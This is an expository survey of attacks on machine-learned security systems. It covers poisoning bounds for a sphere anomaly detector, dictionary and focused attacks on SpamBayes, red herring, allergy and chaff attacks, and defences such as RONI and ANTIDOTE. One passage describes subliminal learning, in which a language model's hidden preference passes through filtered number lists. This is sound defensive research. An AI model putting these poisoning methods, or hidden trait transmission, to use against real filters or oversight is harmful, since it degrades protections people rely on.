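Barreno and colleagues' explanation, that denying service by other means is easier, seems right but incomplete, because it leaves open why attacking the learner should be so unrewarding for this purpose. Part of the reason may be that the attacker does not write the benign messages. Huang and colleagues observe that outside attackers can usually create only malicious inputs. A spammer gains nothing if the filter blocks his own mail, so to cause a useful false positive he has to get it to block mail that somebody else writes. He can do this if he controls some of the training data, because the filter applies what it learned from his messages to everyone's mail. Without that control, he has to influence the legitimate messages themselves.

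Barreno and colleagues mention in passing, outside the table in their 2006 paper, that an attacker who knows the decision boundary could launch an availability attack by manipulating normal inputs so that the classifier gets them wrong. In a hypothetical example, someone who wants to disrupt a mailing list posts a long question in which many ordinary words outweigh a few that spam filters treat as strong evidence of spam. Other members quote only the sentence with the suspicious words when they reply, and some filters block these short replies. This would be a true exploratory availability attack on a learned filter, because the blocked replies are legitimate and nobody has tampered with the training data, but it works only if other people happen to quote the right sentence.

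## The 2006 calculation of what a poisoning attack costs

The taxonomy sorts attacks into classes but does not measure how much effort they take. For one class, the targeted causative integrity attack, Barreno and colleagues also calculated how many inputs the attacker has to send. The analysis goes back to Nelson's 2005 master's thesis on the virus detector. Barreno and colleagues chose a very simple detector because they could analyse it exactly, and did not regard it as the state of the art.

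### A sphere that follows its training data

The detector looks for outliers, meaning inputs unlike those in its training set. It treats each input as a point in a space with one dimension per feature, computes the mean of the training points, and draws a sphere of fixed radius R around that mean. It accepts inputs inside the sphere as normal and flags those outside. The detector retrains in rounds and, as a precaution, adds to its training set only the inputs it has accepted.

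The attacker wants the detector to accept one particular input G, such as a packet used to break into a server. G lies outside the sphere, so the detector would reject it and never train on it. The attacker therefore sends inputs from inside the sphere that pull its centre, the mean, towards G, round after round, until the sphere reaches G. The distance the centre has to move, measured in radii, is the displacement D. If G is four radii from the original centre, D is three.

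The attacker does best to place each point where the line from the current centre to G crosses the boundary of the sphere, exactly one radius from the centre. A point moves the mean more the farther away it is, but the detector rejects any point beyond the boundary, so such a point has no effect. A point off the line would move the mean partly sideways instead of straight towards G.

### Why early points weigh the mean down

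A point added at the boundary moves the mean by a tenth of a radius if the training set already holds 9 points, but by only a hundredth if it holds 99. The attacker's own earlier points also reduce the effect of later ones, because they stay in the training set. Sending all the points at once is therefore a poor strategy. In the basic model, where the attacker supplies all the data, a million points in the first round move the centre by one radius, no farther than a single point would.

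Let M_i be the number of points the attacker has placed by the end of round i. The points he added in that round make up a share 1 − M_{i−1}/M_i of the total, and the centre moves by that share of a radius. Over T rounds, this adds up to

D = T − (M_1/M_2 + M_2/M_3 + … + M_{T−1}/M_T).

The attacker wants the sum in brackets to be as small as possible. If he starts with one point and uses M points in all, the fractions multiply to 1/M whatever his schedule. Positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are all equal, so he should multiply his total by the same factor in every round. This gives the optimal schedule M_i = M^((i−1)/(T−1)). Substituting it into the formula and solving for M gives a lower bound on the number of points he needs:

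M ≥ ((T − 1)/(T − D))^(T − 1).

For D = 3, the figures are as follows.

| Rounds | Lower bound on M | Fewest whole points | Points sent in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27 | 27 | 1, 2, 6, 18 |
| 5 | 16 | 16 | 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| 10 | about 9.6 | 11 | 1 in each of nine rounds, then 2 |
| No limit | e² ≈ 7.4 | 11 | 1 in each of eleven rounds |

In the four-round attack, the centre moves one radius in the first round and two-thirds of a radius in each of the other three, for a total of three radii. Three rounds could never move it that far, because every round after the first moves it less than one radius.

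For longer attacks, the bound is lower than the number of points the attacker actually needs, because the formula allows fractions of a point. An attacker who sends one point per round moves the centre by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T radii after T rounds, which is about 2.93 after 10 rounds and 3.02 after 11. No other attack with ten points moves the centre farther, because two points sent in the same round move it less than two sent in separate rounds.

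The attacker needs 27 points if he takes four rounds, but only 11 if he takes ten. Each additional radius of distance multiplies the number of points by roughly e, or 2.7, so he needs 11 points for D = 3, 31 for D = 4 and 83 for D = 5. Barreno and colleagues pointed out that a tightly fitting sphere is therefore harder to subvert. If the designer halves R, an input that was four radii from the centre is now eight radii away, D rises from 3 to 7, and the attacker needs 616 points instead of 11. But a smaller sphere also rejects more normal inputs.

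### The value of clean data

These numbers are small because the basic model gives no weight to the data that put the sphere in its original position. Barreno and colleagues acknowledged this weakness. The first attack point moves the centre by a whole radius, so a single point is enough whenever D is 1 or less, and many intrusions may lie that close to the boundary. For a detector that starts with N clean points, they gave a stronger bound:

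M ≥ N(e^D − 1).

With N = 1,000 and D = 3, the attacker needs at least about 19,085 points, compared with 11 when there was no clean data. Doubling the clean data doubles the bound. Reaching a nearby target still takes fairly few points, with a bound of about 105 for D = 0.1.

The figure of 19,085 applies to an attacker with unlimited time. For an attacker with T rounds, the same reasoning about equal factors gives a bound of N[(T/(T − D))^T − 1]. This comes to 255,000 points for four rounds and about 34,400 for ten, so spreading the attack over more rounds still greatly reduces the number of points he needs. Nelson later tested gradual poisoning on a detector of unusual network traffic.

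### When the detector discards old data

A lower bound on the attacker's effort is useful to a defender only if real attackers cannot do better. Most of the model's assumptions favour the attacker, who knows the algorithm, the features and the current position of the sphere, and no legitimate data arrives once the attack has started. A real attacker would usually have a harder time. But the model also assumes that the detector never discards old data, which favours the defender.

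Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, called the exponential bound "surprisingly optimistic" because a detector that keeps every training point gradually loses the ability to adapt, which is the purpose of retraining. After a million training points, a new one can move the mean by only about a millionth of a radius, whether it comes from an attacker or from an honest user whose habits have changed.

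Kloft and Laskov therefore analysed a detector that keeps the size of its training set fixed at n points. In the simplest version, each new point takes over a share 1/n of the weight, and the learner reduces the weight of all the older data to make room. The attacker's earlier points no longer accumulate, so every new one moves the centre by the same 1/n of a radius. After i attack points, the displacement is

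D = i/n.

With n = 1,000, the attacker needs 3,000 points for a displacement of three radii and 6,000 for six. For a detector that keeps every point, the corresponding bounds are about 19,085 and 402,000.

Discarding a random old point for each new one gives the same result on average. A detector can instead discard the old point most similar to the new one, to keep its training set varied, but the attacker can adapt by finding the position near an old point where the replacement moves the mean farthest. Kloft and Laskov simulated this attack with 100 training points and 500 attack points, and the centre again moved at a steady rate. With few features, it moved about as slowly as in a detector that keeps every point. With many features, it moved faster than under the simplest rule, according to the longer journal version, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and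 Laskov, 2012).

### When honest traffic continues

Kloft and Laskov also dropped the assumption that honest data stops arriving, which had favoured the attacker. In this version, he supplies a share ν of the incoming points, and the rest come from honest users whose inputs average out at the original centre. When the centre has moved D radii, each attack point pushes it forward by 1/n of a radius and each honest point pulls it back by D/n on average. The pushes and pulls balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected displacement never exceeds

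ν/(1 − ν).

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by at most about 0.053 radii, however long the attack lasts, and one with 20% can move it by at most 0.25 radii. To move it D radii, an attacker needs at least D/(1 + D) of the traffic, an expression of the same form as Kearns and Li's limit on malicious errors. This guarantee is stronger than one that requires the attacker to send exponentially many points, because below that share no number of points is enough. The limit applies to the average displacement, but chance deviations from the average become small when the detector keeps many points.

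The formula overestimates the share of traffic an attacker needs to move the centre three radii, giving 75%, because it assumes that the detector keeps accepting honest inputs wherever the sphere moves. In the model, all honest inputs lie within one radius of the original centre, so once the centre has moved more than two radii, the sphere contains none of them and the detector trains only on the attacker's inputs.

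In the journal version, Kloft and Laskov removed this assumption and added a safeguard. If the detector's false positive rate exceeds a chosen limit, the operator stops the updates and restores an earlier, safe state. With a limit of 0.5%, an attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move the centre by at most about 0.058 radii on average, slightly more than the 0.053 in the simpler calculation. The safeguard requires a reliable estimate of the false positive rate, so Kloft and Laskov suggested holding back new training data for a period such as 24 hours before the detector learns from it.

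### Tests on web traffic

To measure D in practice, Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web requests at a Fraunhofer research institute. They compared a sample of the requests with attacks based on 20 known exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing computer defences. The exploits lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the sphere.

At such short distances, discarding old data makes little difference. With 1,000 training points, an attacker needs 179 attack points to move the centre by 0.179 radii if the detector uses the simplest discarding rule, and at least 196 if it keeps everything. The exponential growth in the 2006 bound matters only at distances of about a radius or more, so it would have given this detector little protection against any of the 20 exploits.

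The detector resisted the attack better when honest traffic continued. Depending on the exploit, the attacker then had to send between 5.5% and 15.2% of all traffic. Kloft and Laskov checked the highest figure by simulation. The attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. They thought sending so many requests could be prohibitive on a busy site. On a site with 1,000 honest requests a day, though, 58 extra requests a day would give the attacker a 5.5% share.

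Kloft and Laskov also tested an attacker who controls all new data, against a detector that held 250 training points and discarded the old point most similar to each new one. The attacker had to replace between 2% and 35% of the training set, depending on the exploit. The centre moved about half as fast as theory predicts for the simplest discarding rule, partly because the ideal attack point seldom corresponds to a real web request. They suggested approximating that point by joining genuine requests, which makes the requests longer and more conspicuous.

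This difficulty is worse for detectors that transform the features before drawing the sphere, because the attacker may calculate the ideal point in the transformed space but find no input that produces it. In 2012, *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a paper on a different learning method, described this as a strong disadvantage for an attacker who uses Kloft and Laskov's approach. Kloft and Laskov had acknowledged that their analysis overestimates the attacker in such cases but, like Barreno and colleagues, preferred this to underestimating him.

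## Attacks sorted by the taxonomy, 2006 to 2009

The sphere detector was a simplified example. The Berkeley group then tried the taxonomy on software in everyday use, the spam filter SpamBayes, which people had downloaded more than 700,000 times. Nelson and colleagues picked it partly because it relies on learning alone, whereas SpamAssassin combines learning with other methods. BogoFilter and SpamAssassin's learning component use the same learning method as SpamBayes, so they may share its weaknesses.

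### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes splits a message into tokens, which are mostly words but also include parts of web addresses and headers. It records whether a token occurs in a message and ignores how often. For each token w, it compares a, the share of spam training messages that contain w, with b, the share of legitimate ones:

P(w) = a/(a + b).

In the earlier example of the business rival, "invoice" occurred in 0.2% of spam and 4% of legitimate mail, so P was about 0.05. After the rival's 100 messages, the word occurred in 9.3% of spam, and P rose to 0.70.

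P is unreliable for a token that has occurred only once or twice, so SpamBayes pulls it towards 0.5. With the default settings, the final score is

q(w) = (0.5 + N(w)·P(w))/(1 + N(w)),

where N(w) is the number of training messages that contain w. A token that has occurred in one spam message and nowhere else has a P of 1 but a q of only 0.75. Nelson points out that this adjustment also prevents a simple attack. Without it, any token found only in legitimate mail would score 0, and a spammer could get a message through by including a single such token.

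To label a new message, SpamBayes takes the tokens whose scores are farthest from 0.5, up to 150 of them, and ignores any that score between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them by Fisher's method, a statistical test for pooling independent pieces of evidence. Let S be the probability that the same number of random scores between 0 and 1 would have a smaller product than the message's token scores. S is close to 1 if the token scores are high. H is the same probability calculated from 1 − q(w), so it is close to 1 if the token scores are low. The message's score is

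I = (S + 1 − H)/2.

By default, SpamBayes labels a message "spam" if I is above 0.9, "ham" if it is 0.15 or less, and "unsure" in between. Three tokens that each score 0.9 give an I of 0.98, so the message is labeled "spam". If the message also contains three tokens that each score 0.1, S and H are equal, I is 0.5, and the label is "unsure". Nelson considers "unsure" nearly as bad as "spam" for a legitimate message, because the user has to search through the unsure messages to find it.

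An attacker can change the scores of rare tokens much more easily than those of common ones. Suppose the training set holds 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate messages. An unusual surname occurs in one legitimate message, while "meeting" occurs in 2,000 legitimate messages and 1,000 spam messages. The surname scores 0.25 and "meeting" scores 0.33. If an attacker adds ten spam messages that contain both, the surname's score rises to 0.87, but the score of "meeting" rises only to 0.34. If the attacker adds 100 instead, the scores are 0.99 and 0.35. However, a rare token is less likely to occur in the mail that the attacker wants to block.

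### From the taxonomy to two attacks

According to Barreno, the group used the taxonomy to find kinds of attack that researchers had largely neglected. Spammers were already disguising suspicious words and adding innocent ones, both exploratory integrity attacks that several papers had studied in detail. The group chose to study causative availability attacks instead.

Nelson and colleagues derived two such attacks from one problem. The attacker writes a message that the filter will train on as spam, and wants to maximize the average spam score of the victim's next legitimate message. Adding a word to the attack message raises that word's score without changing the scores of other words, and this generally raises the score of any message containing the word. It therefore helps to add any word that the next message might contain. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should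 include every possible word, while one who knows the exact message to block needs only the words in that message.

Nelson later qualified this argument. SpamBayes uses at most 150 tokens and ignores scores near 0.5, so raising a word's score does not always raise the message's score. The attacks are therefore optimal only for a simplified version of the problem.

### The dictionary attack

An attacker can't send a message containing every possible token, so they have to use a long word list. Nelson and colleagues tried the 98,568 words of the Aspell English dictionary and the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of postings from Usenet, an early online discussion system. They called this the dictionary attack. It is indiscriminate because it is meant to block legitimate mail of all kinds until the user gives up on the filter.

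The test mail came from a public collection prepared for the 2005 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). It holds 92,189 messages, of which 52,790 are spam and 39,399 are legitimate. Most of the legitimate mail comes from the energy company Enron, whose e-mail became public as evidence in court. For the results published in 2010, Barreno and colleagues drew training sets of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam. About ten messages in each set, or 1%, were attack messages. The filters then labelled other legitimate messages as follows.

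| Attack | Ham | Unsure | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet word list | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every token (simulated) | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The Usenet list was shorter than the dictionary but did more damage, because it included slang and common misspellings that also occur in e-mail. All three attacks raised the share of spam that the filter labelled correctly from 80% to between 98% and 100%, so an administrator who looked only at missed spam would have thought the filter had improved.

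In the 2008 experiment, with training sets of 10,000 messages, the Usenet attack at 1% caused errors on 36% of legitimate mail. The 2010 figure is 53%, counting "unsure" as an error. Barreno and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the later training sets were a tenth the size.

The figure of 1% makes the attack look smaller than it is. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that 204 attack messages, 2% of the training set, contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the clean messages together. Each attack message was therefore roughly 300 times as long as an average clean one. But they argued that the number of messages is more visible than the number of tokens, and that an attack with fewer tokens would probably be harder to detect. In a version reported in Nelson's dissertation, an attack using only the 25,000 most frequent Usenet words still made the filter unusable at 1%.

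In *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) wondered how big the attack messages had to be and suggested limiting the number of tokens the filter learns from each one. Mason also considered the attack very similar to one in a 2004 technical report, and had not seen spammers use it in the four years since. Nelson, however, reproduces four real messages that look suspiciously like dictionary or focused attacks. They advertise nothing, and three contain many rare words. They might be attempts at poisoning, but no one can tell from their contents alone what the senders intended.

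### The focused attack

The focused attack is targeted, because the attacker wants to block one particular legitimate message and knows or guesses some of its words. In the earlier example of two firms bidding for a contract, one firm could fill its spam with the names of its competitor and the competitor's products and employees. If bids follow a common template, it can guess more of the text.

Barreno and colleagues simulated this by giving the attacker a random share of the target's tokens. The attack messages again made up 1% of a training set of about 1,000. The labels SpamBayes gave the target messages, averaged over 35 attacks, were as follows.

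| Share of tokens guessed | Ham | Unsure | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

An attacker who guesses half the tokens prevents about 94% of the targets from being labelled ham. Most of these are labelled "unsure", however, so a user who reads unsure messages would still find them. To get most targets labelled spam, the attacker has to know far more of the text.

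The attack can succeed with partial knowledge because the spam scores of the words the attacker includes rise much more than the scores of the omitted words fall. Each attack message increases the total number of spam messages but not the number that contain the omitted words, so those words look slightly more typical of legitimate mail.

Choosing the known tokens at random is a simplification. A competitor can most easily guess common words, whose scores barely move, but may also know rare names, whose scores move a lot. So the experiment does not show how many words a real competitor would need to know.

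The 2008 version of the experiment used 300 attack messages and an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30% of the tokens, the attack changed the label of 60% of the 20 targets. These figures are harder to interpret because Nelson and colleagues describe the 300 messages as 16% of the original training set, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.

Focused attack messages can be about as long as ordinary e-mail and affect little besides the target, so they are harder to notice than messages containing a whole dictionary and were harder to stop with RONI. This defence, proposed in the same paper, rejects training messages that make the filter less accurate.

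### False features in worm signatures

In 2005, Newsome, Karp and Song built Polygraph, which learns signatures for recognising worms that change their appearance from copy to copy. A year later, their paper *Paragraph* described ways to mislead it.

One of Polygraph's learners produces conjunctions, rules that flag traffic only if it contains every feature on a list. In a red herring attack, which is a causative integrity attack, the attacker adds the same unnecessary features to every copy of the worm that the learner trains on. The resulting signature requires those features, so the attacker can get later copies through by leaving them out.

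Another of Polygraph's learners adds up evidence from many features, much as a naive Bayes filter does. In a correlated outlier attack, the attacker adds features of normal traffic to the worm. The learner counts them as evidence of a worm and blocks normal traffic that contains them, which is an availability violation. In both attacks, the attacker adds harmless features to malicious training examples, but the resulting error depends on the learner. A learner that requires every feature becomes too narrow and misses the worm instead.

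SpamBayes also adds up evidence, so the dictionary and focused attacks are closely related to the correlated outlier attack. Newsome, Karp and Song had briefly suggested using their attack on spam filters. Nelson and colleagues objected that some of its assumptions do not fit SpamBayes, including the assumption that the learner uses only features typical of harmful inputs. They also noted that Newsome, Karp and Song had not evaluated the attack against a real system.

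In *Allergy Attack against Automatic Signature Generation* (2006) and a 2007 sequel, Chung and Mok attacked Autograph, which generates worm signatures in two steps. It first looks for machines that behave as if infected, such as those that scan the network for other machines. It then looks for patterns in the traffic from those machines and writes rules to block traffic that matches. The attacker scans the network so that Autograph treats his machine as infected, and then sends traffic that imitates legitimate requests to a particular website or service. Autograph produces a rule that blocks the real requests too. Like the focused attack on SpamBayes, this is a targeted causative availability attack.

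### Imitating normal traffic and changing what counts as normal

Fogla and Lee's *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems* (2006) studies attackers who do not tamper with the detector's training. In a polymorphic blending attack, the attacker encrypts harmful traffic so that its statistics match those of normal traffic. How closely they must match depends on the detector. Barreno and colleagues point out that a text generated to have the right frequencies of word pairs will fool a model that counts single words, but not one that counts sequences of three words.

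Tan, Killourhy and Maxion had exploited a similar limit in 2002 in stide, which checks short runs of system calls much as Forrest's detector does. They rewrote two known exploits so that the shortest run of calls not found in normal use was longer than the runs stide examined. The exploits did the same damage, but every run stide checked was already in its record of normal use.

Both of these are exploratory integrity attacks. An attacker can also let harmful traffic through by changing what the detector learns to accept as normal. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) did this to a detector for large computer networks that link cities. The detector learns the main patterns in how traffic rises and falls across the network and raises an alarm when traffic departs from them. The attacker plans to flood a particular route later to make a service unavailable.

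During training, the attacker sends varying amounts of extra traffic, called chaff, along that route. The detector models normal traffic using the patterns that account for the most variation, so the chaff pulls the model towards the route. A later flood then deviates less from the model. The attack on the sphere detector moved the centre of the normal data, whereas this one changes the directions in which normal data can vary. Nelson reports that 10% extra traffic made the detector much worse at distinguishing floods from normal traffic.

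A sudden burst of chaff might set off an alarm, so Rubinstein and colleagues also tested a gradual version, which they named the boiling frog attack. Huang and colleagues report tests in which the amount of chaff grew by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% each week. At the two faster rates, the detector missed many more floods within a few weeks. The slower rates took many weeks to have the same effect but were harder to notice.

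These are causative integrity attacks. Huang and colleagues also call them targeted, because the attacker wants to hide a flood on one route. The flood is meant to deny service to the network's users, but the detector's failure is a false negative, so the same attack can violate both the classifier's integrity goal and the availability of the system it protects.

### The literature in eight classes

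In 2010, Barreno and colleagues sorted earlier attacks into their eight classes. Their table includes *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), in which Lowd and Meek studied how to get spam past a filter by adding words, and *Inferring Internet Denial-of-Service Activity* (2006) by Moore and colleagues.

| | Integrity violation | Availability violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative, targeted** | Kearns and Li; Newsome, Karp and Song | Kearns and Li; Newsome, Karp and Song; Chung and Mok; Nelson and colleagues |
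| **Causative, indiscriminate** | Kearns and Li; Newsome, Karp and Song | Kearns and Li; Newsome, Karp and Song; Chung and Mok; Nelson and colleagues |
| **Exploratory, targeted** | Tan and colleagues; Lowd and Meek (both papers); Wittel and Wu | Moore and colleagues |
| **Exploratory, indiscriminate** | Fogla and Lee; Lowd and Meek (*Good Word Attacks*); Wittel and Wu | Moore and colleagues |

The exploratory integrity classes contained the most works, five, all of which dealt only with attacks of this kind. The causative integrity classes contained two, one of them Kearns and Li's theory, which covers every kind of causative attack. The exploratory availability classes contained only one work, and it concerns attacks on systems that do not learn. The causative availability classes contained four, including Kearns and Li's theory again and one work by the Berkeley group itself.

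The table understates how much work existed. It omits the 2004 experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common words to training spam, which would belong with the causative availability attacks. It also omits Wagner and Soto's mimicry attacks, although Barreno and colleagues discuss them in their text. The gradual poisoning of the network detector is missing too, and would have given the causative integrity classes a second attack on a particular system.

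Specificity separated the published attacks much less than the other two axes did. Every causative work and the only exploratory availability entry appear in both the targeted and the indiscriminate row, so the rows differ only in exploratory integrity attacks. Many methods work for either aim. For example, an attacker who adds words to training spam can use the words of one message or those of a whole language.

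### Labels and features outside the attacker's control

The taxonomy does not indicate whether an attacker can carry out a given attack on a particular system. Barreno and colleagues note that one limit is who assigns the labels. If messages are labelled by hand, the attacker's count as spam. This helps an attacker who wants the filter to block legitimate mail, but an attacker who wants it to accept his spam would do better with messages labelled as legitimate.

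Nelson studied this case under the name "pseudospam". The attacker sends harmless text, for instance from newspaper articles, with headers like those of the spam he plans to send later. Some users may not consider such messages offensive enough to mark as spam. If the filter trains on them as legitimate mail, it learns to treat the headers as signs of legitimate mail. An attacker who controlled less than 10% of the training data got almost 90% of his later spam to the user. Nelson found this attack less well motivated than the other two, because it depends on users mislabeling the messages or failing to correct the wrong labels.

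Other systems assign labels automatically. Autograph treats a machine as infected if it scans the network, so Chung and Mok's attacker could get his traffic labelled as harmful at any time by scanning. The network detector uses no labels and treats all its training traffic as normal, so chaff in that traffic could widen the range of traffic it accepts.

The attacker cannot alter every feature. An intrusion has to keep working after he disguises it, so Tan and colleagues needed sequences of system calls that a computer could run. Chung and Mok found that some parts of a web request are easy to forge, but the address of the target machine may be hard to fake. The attacker in the SpamBayes experiments could not choose his email headers freely. An attacker who controls every packet leaving his own machine still may not control what the detector receives, because routers along the way can alter,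 delay or reorder the packets.

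## Defences proposed from 2006 to 2010 and how they fared

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues matched defences to the classes in their taxonomy. They tested none of the defences and called this part of the paper speculative.

| | Integrity violation | Availability violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative, targeted** | Regularisation, randomisation | Regularisation, randomisation |
| **Causative, indiscriminate** | Regularisation | Regularisation |
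| **Exploratory, targeted** | Information hiding, randomisation | Information hiding |
| **Exploratory, indiscriminate** | Information hiding | Information hiding |

Regularisation, which penalises complicated classifiers, is meant to smooth out irregularities that an attacker might exploit and to let the designer build in prior knowledge, from experts or from related data. The more the learner relies on this knowledge, the less the attacker's data can change what it learns.

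SpamBayes regularises its word scores by pulling them towards 0.5, but the dictionary attack worked anyway. A stronger pull would help only up to a point. In the earlier example of a surname found in one legitimate message, ten attack messages raised the surname's score from 0.25 to 0.87. With ten times the pull, the score would rise only from 0.45 to 0.71. But SpamBayes ignores scores between 0.4 and 0.6, so even before the attack the surname would no longer help legitimate mail get through. An attacker who sent 100 messages would still raise the score to 0.95, even with the stronger pull.

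Randomisation means placing the decision boundary partly at random. A targeted attacker has to move the boundary past one particular input, so he must do extra work to be sure of success if he can't tell exactly where the boundary is. An indiscriminate attacker cares less about small movements of the boundary, because he can use any inputs that end up on the side he wants. Randomisation also makes the classifier misclassify ordinary inputs more often, and Barreno and colleagues left open how much randomisation a designer should use.

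Information hiding means keeping the training data, the features or the decision boundary secret from attackers. Barreno and colleagues thought keeping the features secret might be realistic for a system with few installations. Training a separate detector at each site also makes the detectors harder to copy, but each one then has little data and cannot learn about a new intrusion until that intrusion reaches its site.

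One of two further proposals not in the table was to detect attacks. After each round of training, the defender would run the classifier on a test set of known intrusions, variants of them and random inputs that resemble them. If the classifier missed unusually many, somebody might have tampered with the training data. To detect probing, the defender could look for a sudden cluster of inputs near the decision boundary. Barreno and colleagues compared this to detecting port scans, in which an intruder checks which services a machine offers, and noted that port scanning had already become an arms race.

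The other proposal was disinformation. A defender might trick an attacker into believing that the detector had never been trained on a particular intrusion, much as poisoned data misleads a learner. An increase in attempts at that intrusion would then show that somebody was attacking.

Most of these measures have drawbacks even when nobody attacks. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues described a general trade-off in which changes that make a learner more robust in the worst case usually make it less effective on average. By then, they had also taken measurements of a defence of their own.

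### RONI: testing a message before training on it

Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) is a form of data sanitisation, which means removing harmful examples from the training set before the learner uses them. To test a training message, the defender trains one filter without it and another with it, runs both on a quiz set of messages whose labels are known, and rejects the message if the second filter does substantially worse.

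Any single message changes a filter a little, so the defender needs to know how much harm is normal. In the SpamBayes experiments, Barreno and colleagues started with about 1,000 messages, half of them spam, and set aside 25 spam and 25 legitimate messages for calibration. From the remaining 950, they drew three pairs of sets, each with 100 messages for training and 100 for testing. They added each calibration message to each training set and recorded the changes in the number of spam and the number of legitimate test messages that the filter labelled correctly. They then did the same with each new message. RONI rejected a message if either change, averaged over the three pairs, was more than three standard deviations below the calibration median.

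Using the small training sets takes a lot of computation, but it makes the effect of one message easier to see. A dictionary-attack message added to 100 others makes up about 1% of the data, the same share as the whole attack in the earlier experiments.

RONI rejected every dictionary-attack message, whichever word list the attacker used. Each message's harm was more than five standard deviations from the median, so the result did not depend on the exact threshold. With the attack messages removed, the filter again labelled 95% of legitimate mail correctly, compared with 47% under the Usenet attack.

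Barreno and colleagues also ran RONI on 1,000 messages that contained no attack. It wrongly rejected 2.8% of the legitimate messages and 3.1% of the spam. A filter trained on the remaining messages correctly labelled 95% of legitimate mail, down from 97%, and 87% of spam, up from 80%. They had expected that losing training data would only make the filter worse, and suggested that training on some ordinary messages does the filter more harm than good.

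RONI did much worse against the focused attack. It removed only 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the words in the target message, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. In the second case, the filter still labelled 66% of the targets as spam and 21% as legitimate.

In the example of the two bidding firms, RONI accepts the attack messages because few quiz messages mention the competitor or its products, so training on the attack barely changes how the filter labels the quiz. The defender can't add the bid to the quiz because it hasn't arrived yet. Even if a quiz set included a similar message, blocking it would add only one error among 300 messages. RONI catches more of the attack messages when the attacker knows more of the bid, probably because they then include more everyday words that also occur in other mail.

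Whether the defence worked depended largely on the attack's specificity, which had hardly distinguished the published attacks from one another. A test of overall accuracy can detect an attack that disrupts the filtering of mail in general, but to detect a targeted attack, the defender would need some idea of the target.

RONI also increased training time about a hundredfold, though Barreno and colleagues had not optimised their program or run it in parallel. It might slow learning too, because a new type of spam can look more like legitimate mail than like old spam, and RONI may then reject correctly labelled examples. The researchers left open whether the defence's benefits outweighed these drawbacks in practice.

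RONI also depends on a trustworthy initial set of messages, from which it draws its small training sets and quizzes. It tests messages one at a time, so an attacker might try to spread the damage over many messages that each do little harm. Barreno and colleagues did not test an attack designed to get past RONI.

### Later attacks on data sanitisation

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks of that kind against other filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. These filters discard training examples that look abnormal, such as those far from their nearest neighbours or from the centre of their class. The attacker places poisoned examples close together so that each looks ordinary, then searches for the positions that do the most damage while still passing the filter. By adding 3% poisoned data, they raised the error rate of a spam classifier trained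 on Enron mail from 3% to 24%. They did not attack RONI, which measures the damage directly, but their results show that a filter's success against older attacks is poor evidence of how it will perform against an attacker who plans for it.

More recent work on language models suggests that inspecting the content of training examples can fail even without an attacker. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a language model to answer as if it loved owls, had it write lists of numbers, and removed every answer that contained anything else. They then trained a second copy of the original model on these lists. The share of answers in which this copy named the owl as its favourite animal rose from about 12% to more than 60%. The effect generally did not appear when the two models came from different base models. No reader could have detected the preference for owls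 in the numbers, and a test of general accuracy would also have missed it unless it included questions about animals.

### Robust statistics and ANTIDOTE

Huang and colleagues distinguish data sanitisation from robust learning, which leaves suspicious data in the training set but limits its effect. Robust learning methods come from robust statistics, which assumes that most data follows a known pattern while a small share may be arbitrarily bad.

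Suppose a network link carries 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12 units of traffic on five days. The mean is 10.4 and the median is 10. If an attacker changes the 12 to 1,000, the mean rises to 208 but the median is still 10. Statisticians measure this difference by the breakdown point, the share of the data an attacker must control to move the result as far as they like. The breakdown point is 50% for the median and effectively zero for the mean, because changing one value is enough to move the mean however large the data set is.

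The influence function measures how much a small amount of contamination at a given value changes an estimate. The mean's influence function grows without limit as the value becomes more extreme, but the median's is bounded.

An attacker can still influence a method with a high breakdown point. If he controls 20% of the values and makes them all huge, the median of the whole set moves from the 50th to the 62.5th percentile of the honest data, though he cannot push it beyond the range of that data. Barreno and colleagues also cite work by Christmann and Steinwart (2004) suggesting that some common loss functions, combined with regularisation, have bounded influence. This gives the 2006 proposal to use regularisation some theoretical support, but only for a suitable choice of loss.

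In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) applied robust statistics to the network detector they had poisoned with chaff. The original detector finds its normal patterns by principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the directions of greatest variance in the data. Variance depends on squared distances from the mean, so even a moderate amount of chaff can have a large effect.

ANTIDOTE replaces variance with the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the values from their median. In the five-day example, this stays at 1 when the attacker changes the last value, while the standard deviation rises from about 1 to about 396. To find the direction with the largest median absolute deviation, the program starts with a candidate and tries a grid of angles between it and each axis of the data. It keeps the best angle and repeats the search over a narrower range. It then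 removes the variation along that direction from the data and looks for the next one.

The original formula for the alarm threshold assumed that the traffic left unexplained follows a normal distribution, but Nelson found that extreme values were much more common than a normal distribution predicts. ANTIDOTE also replaces this with a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values, and fits it with medians so that outliers cannot easily move the threshold.

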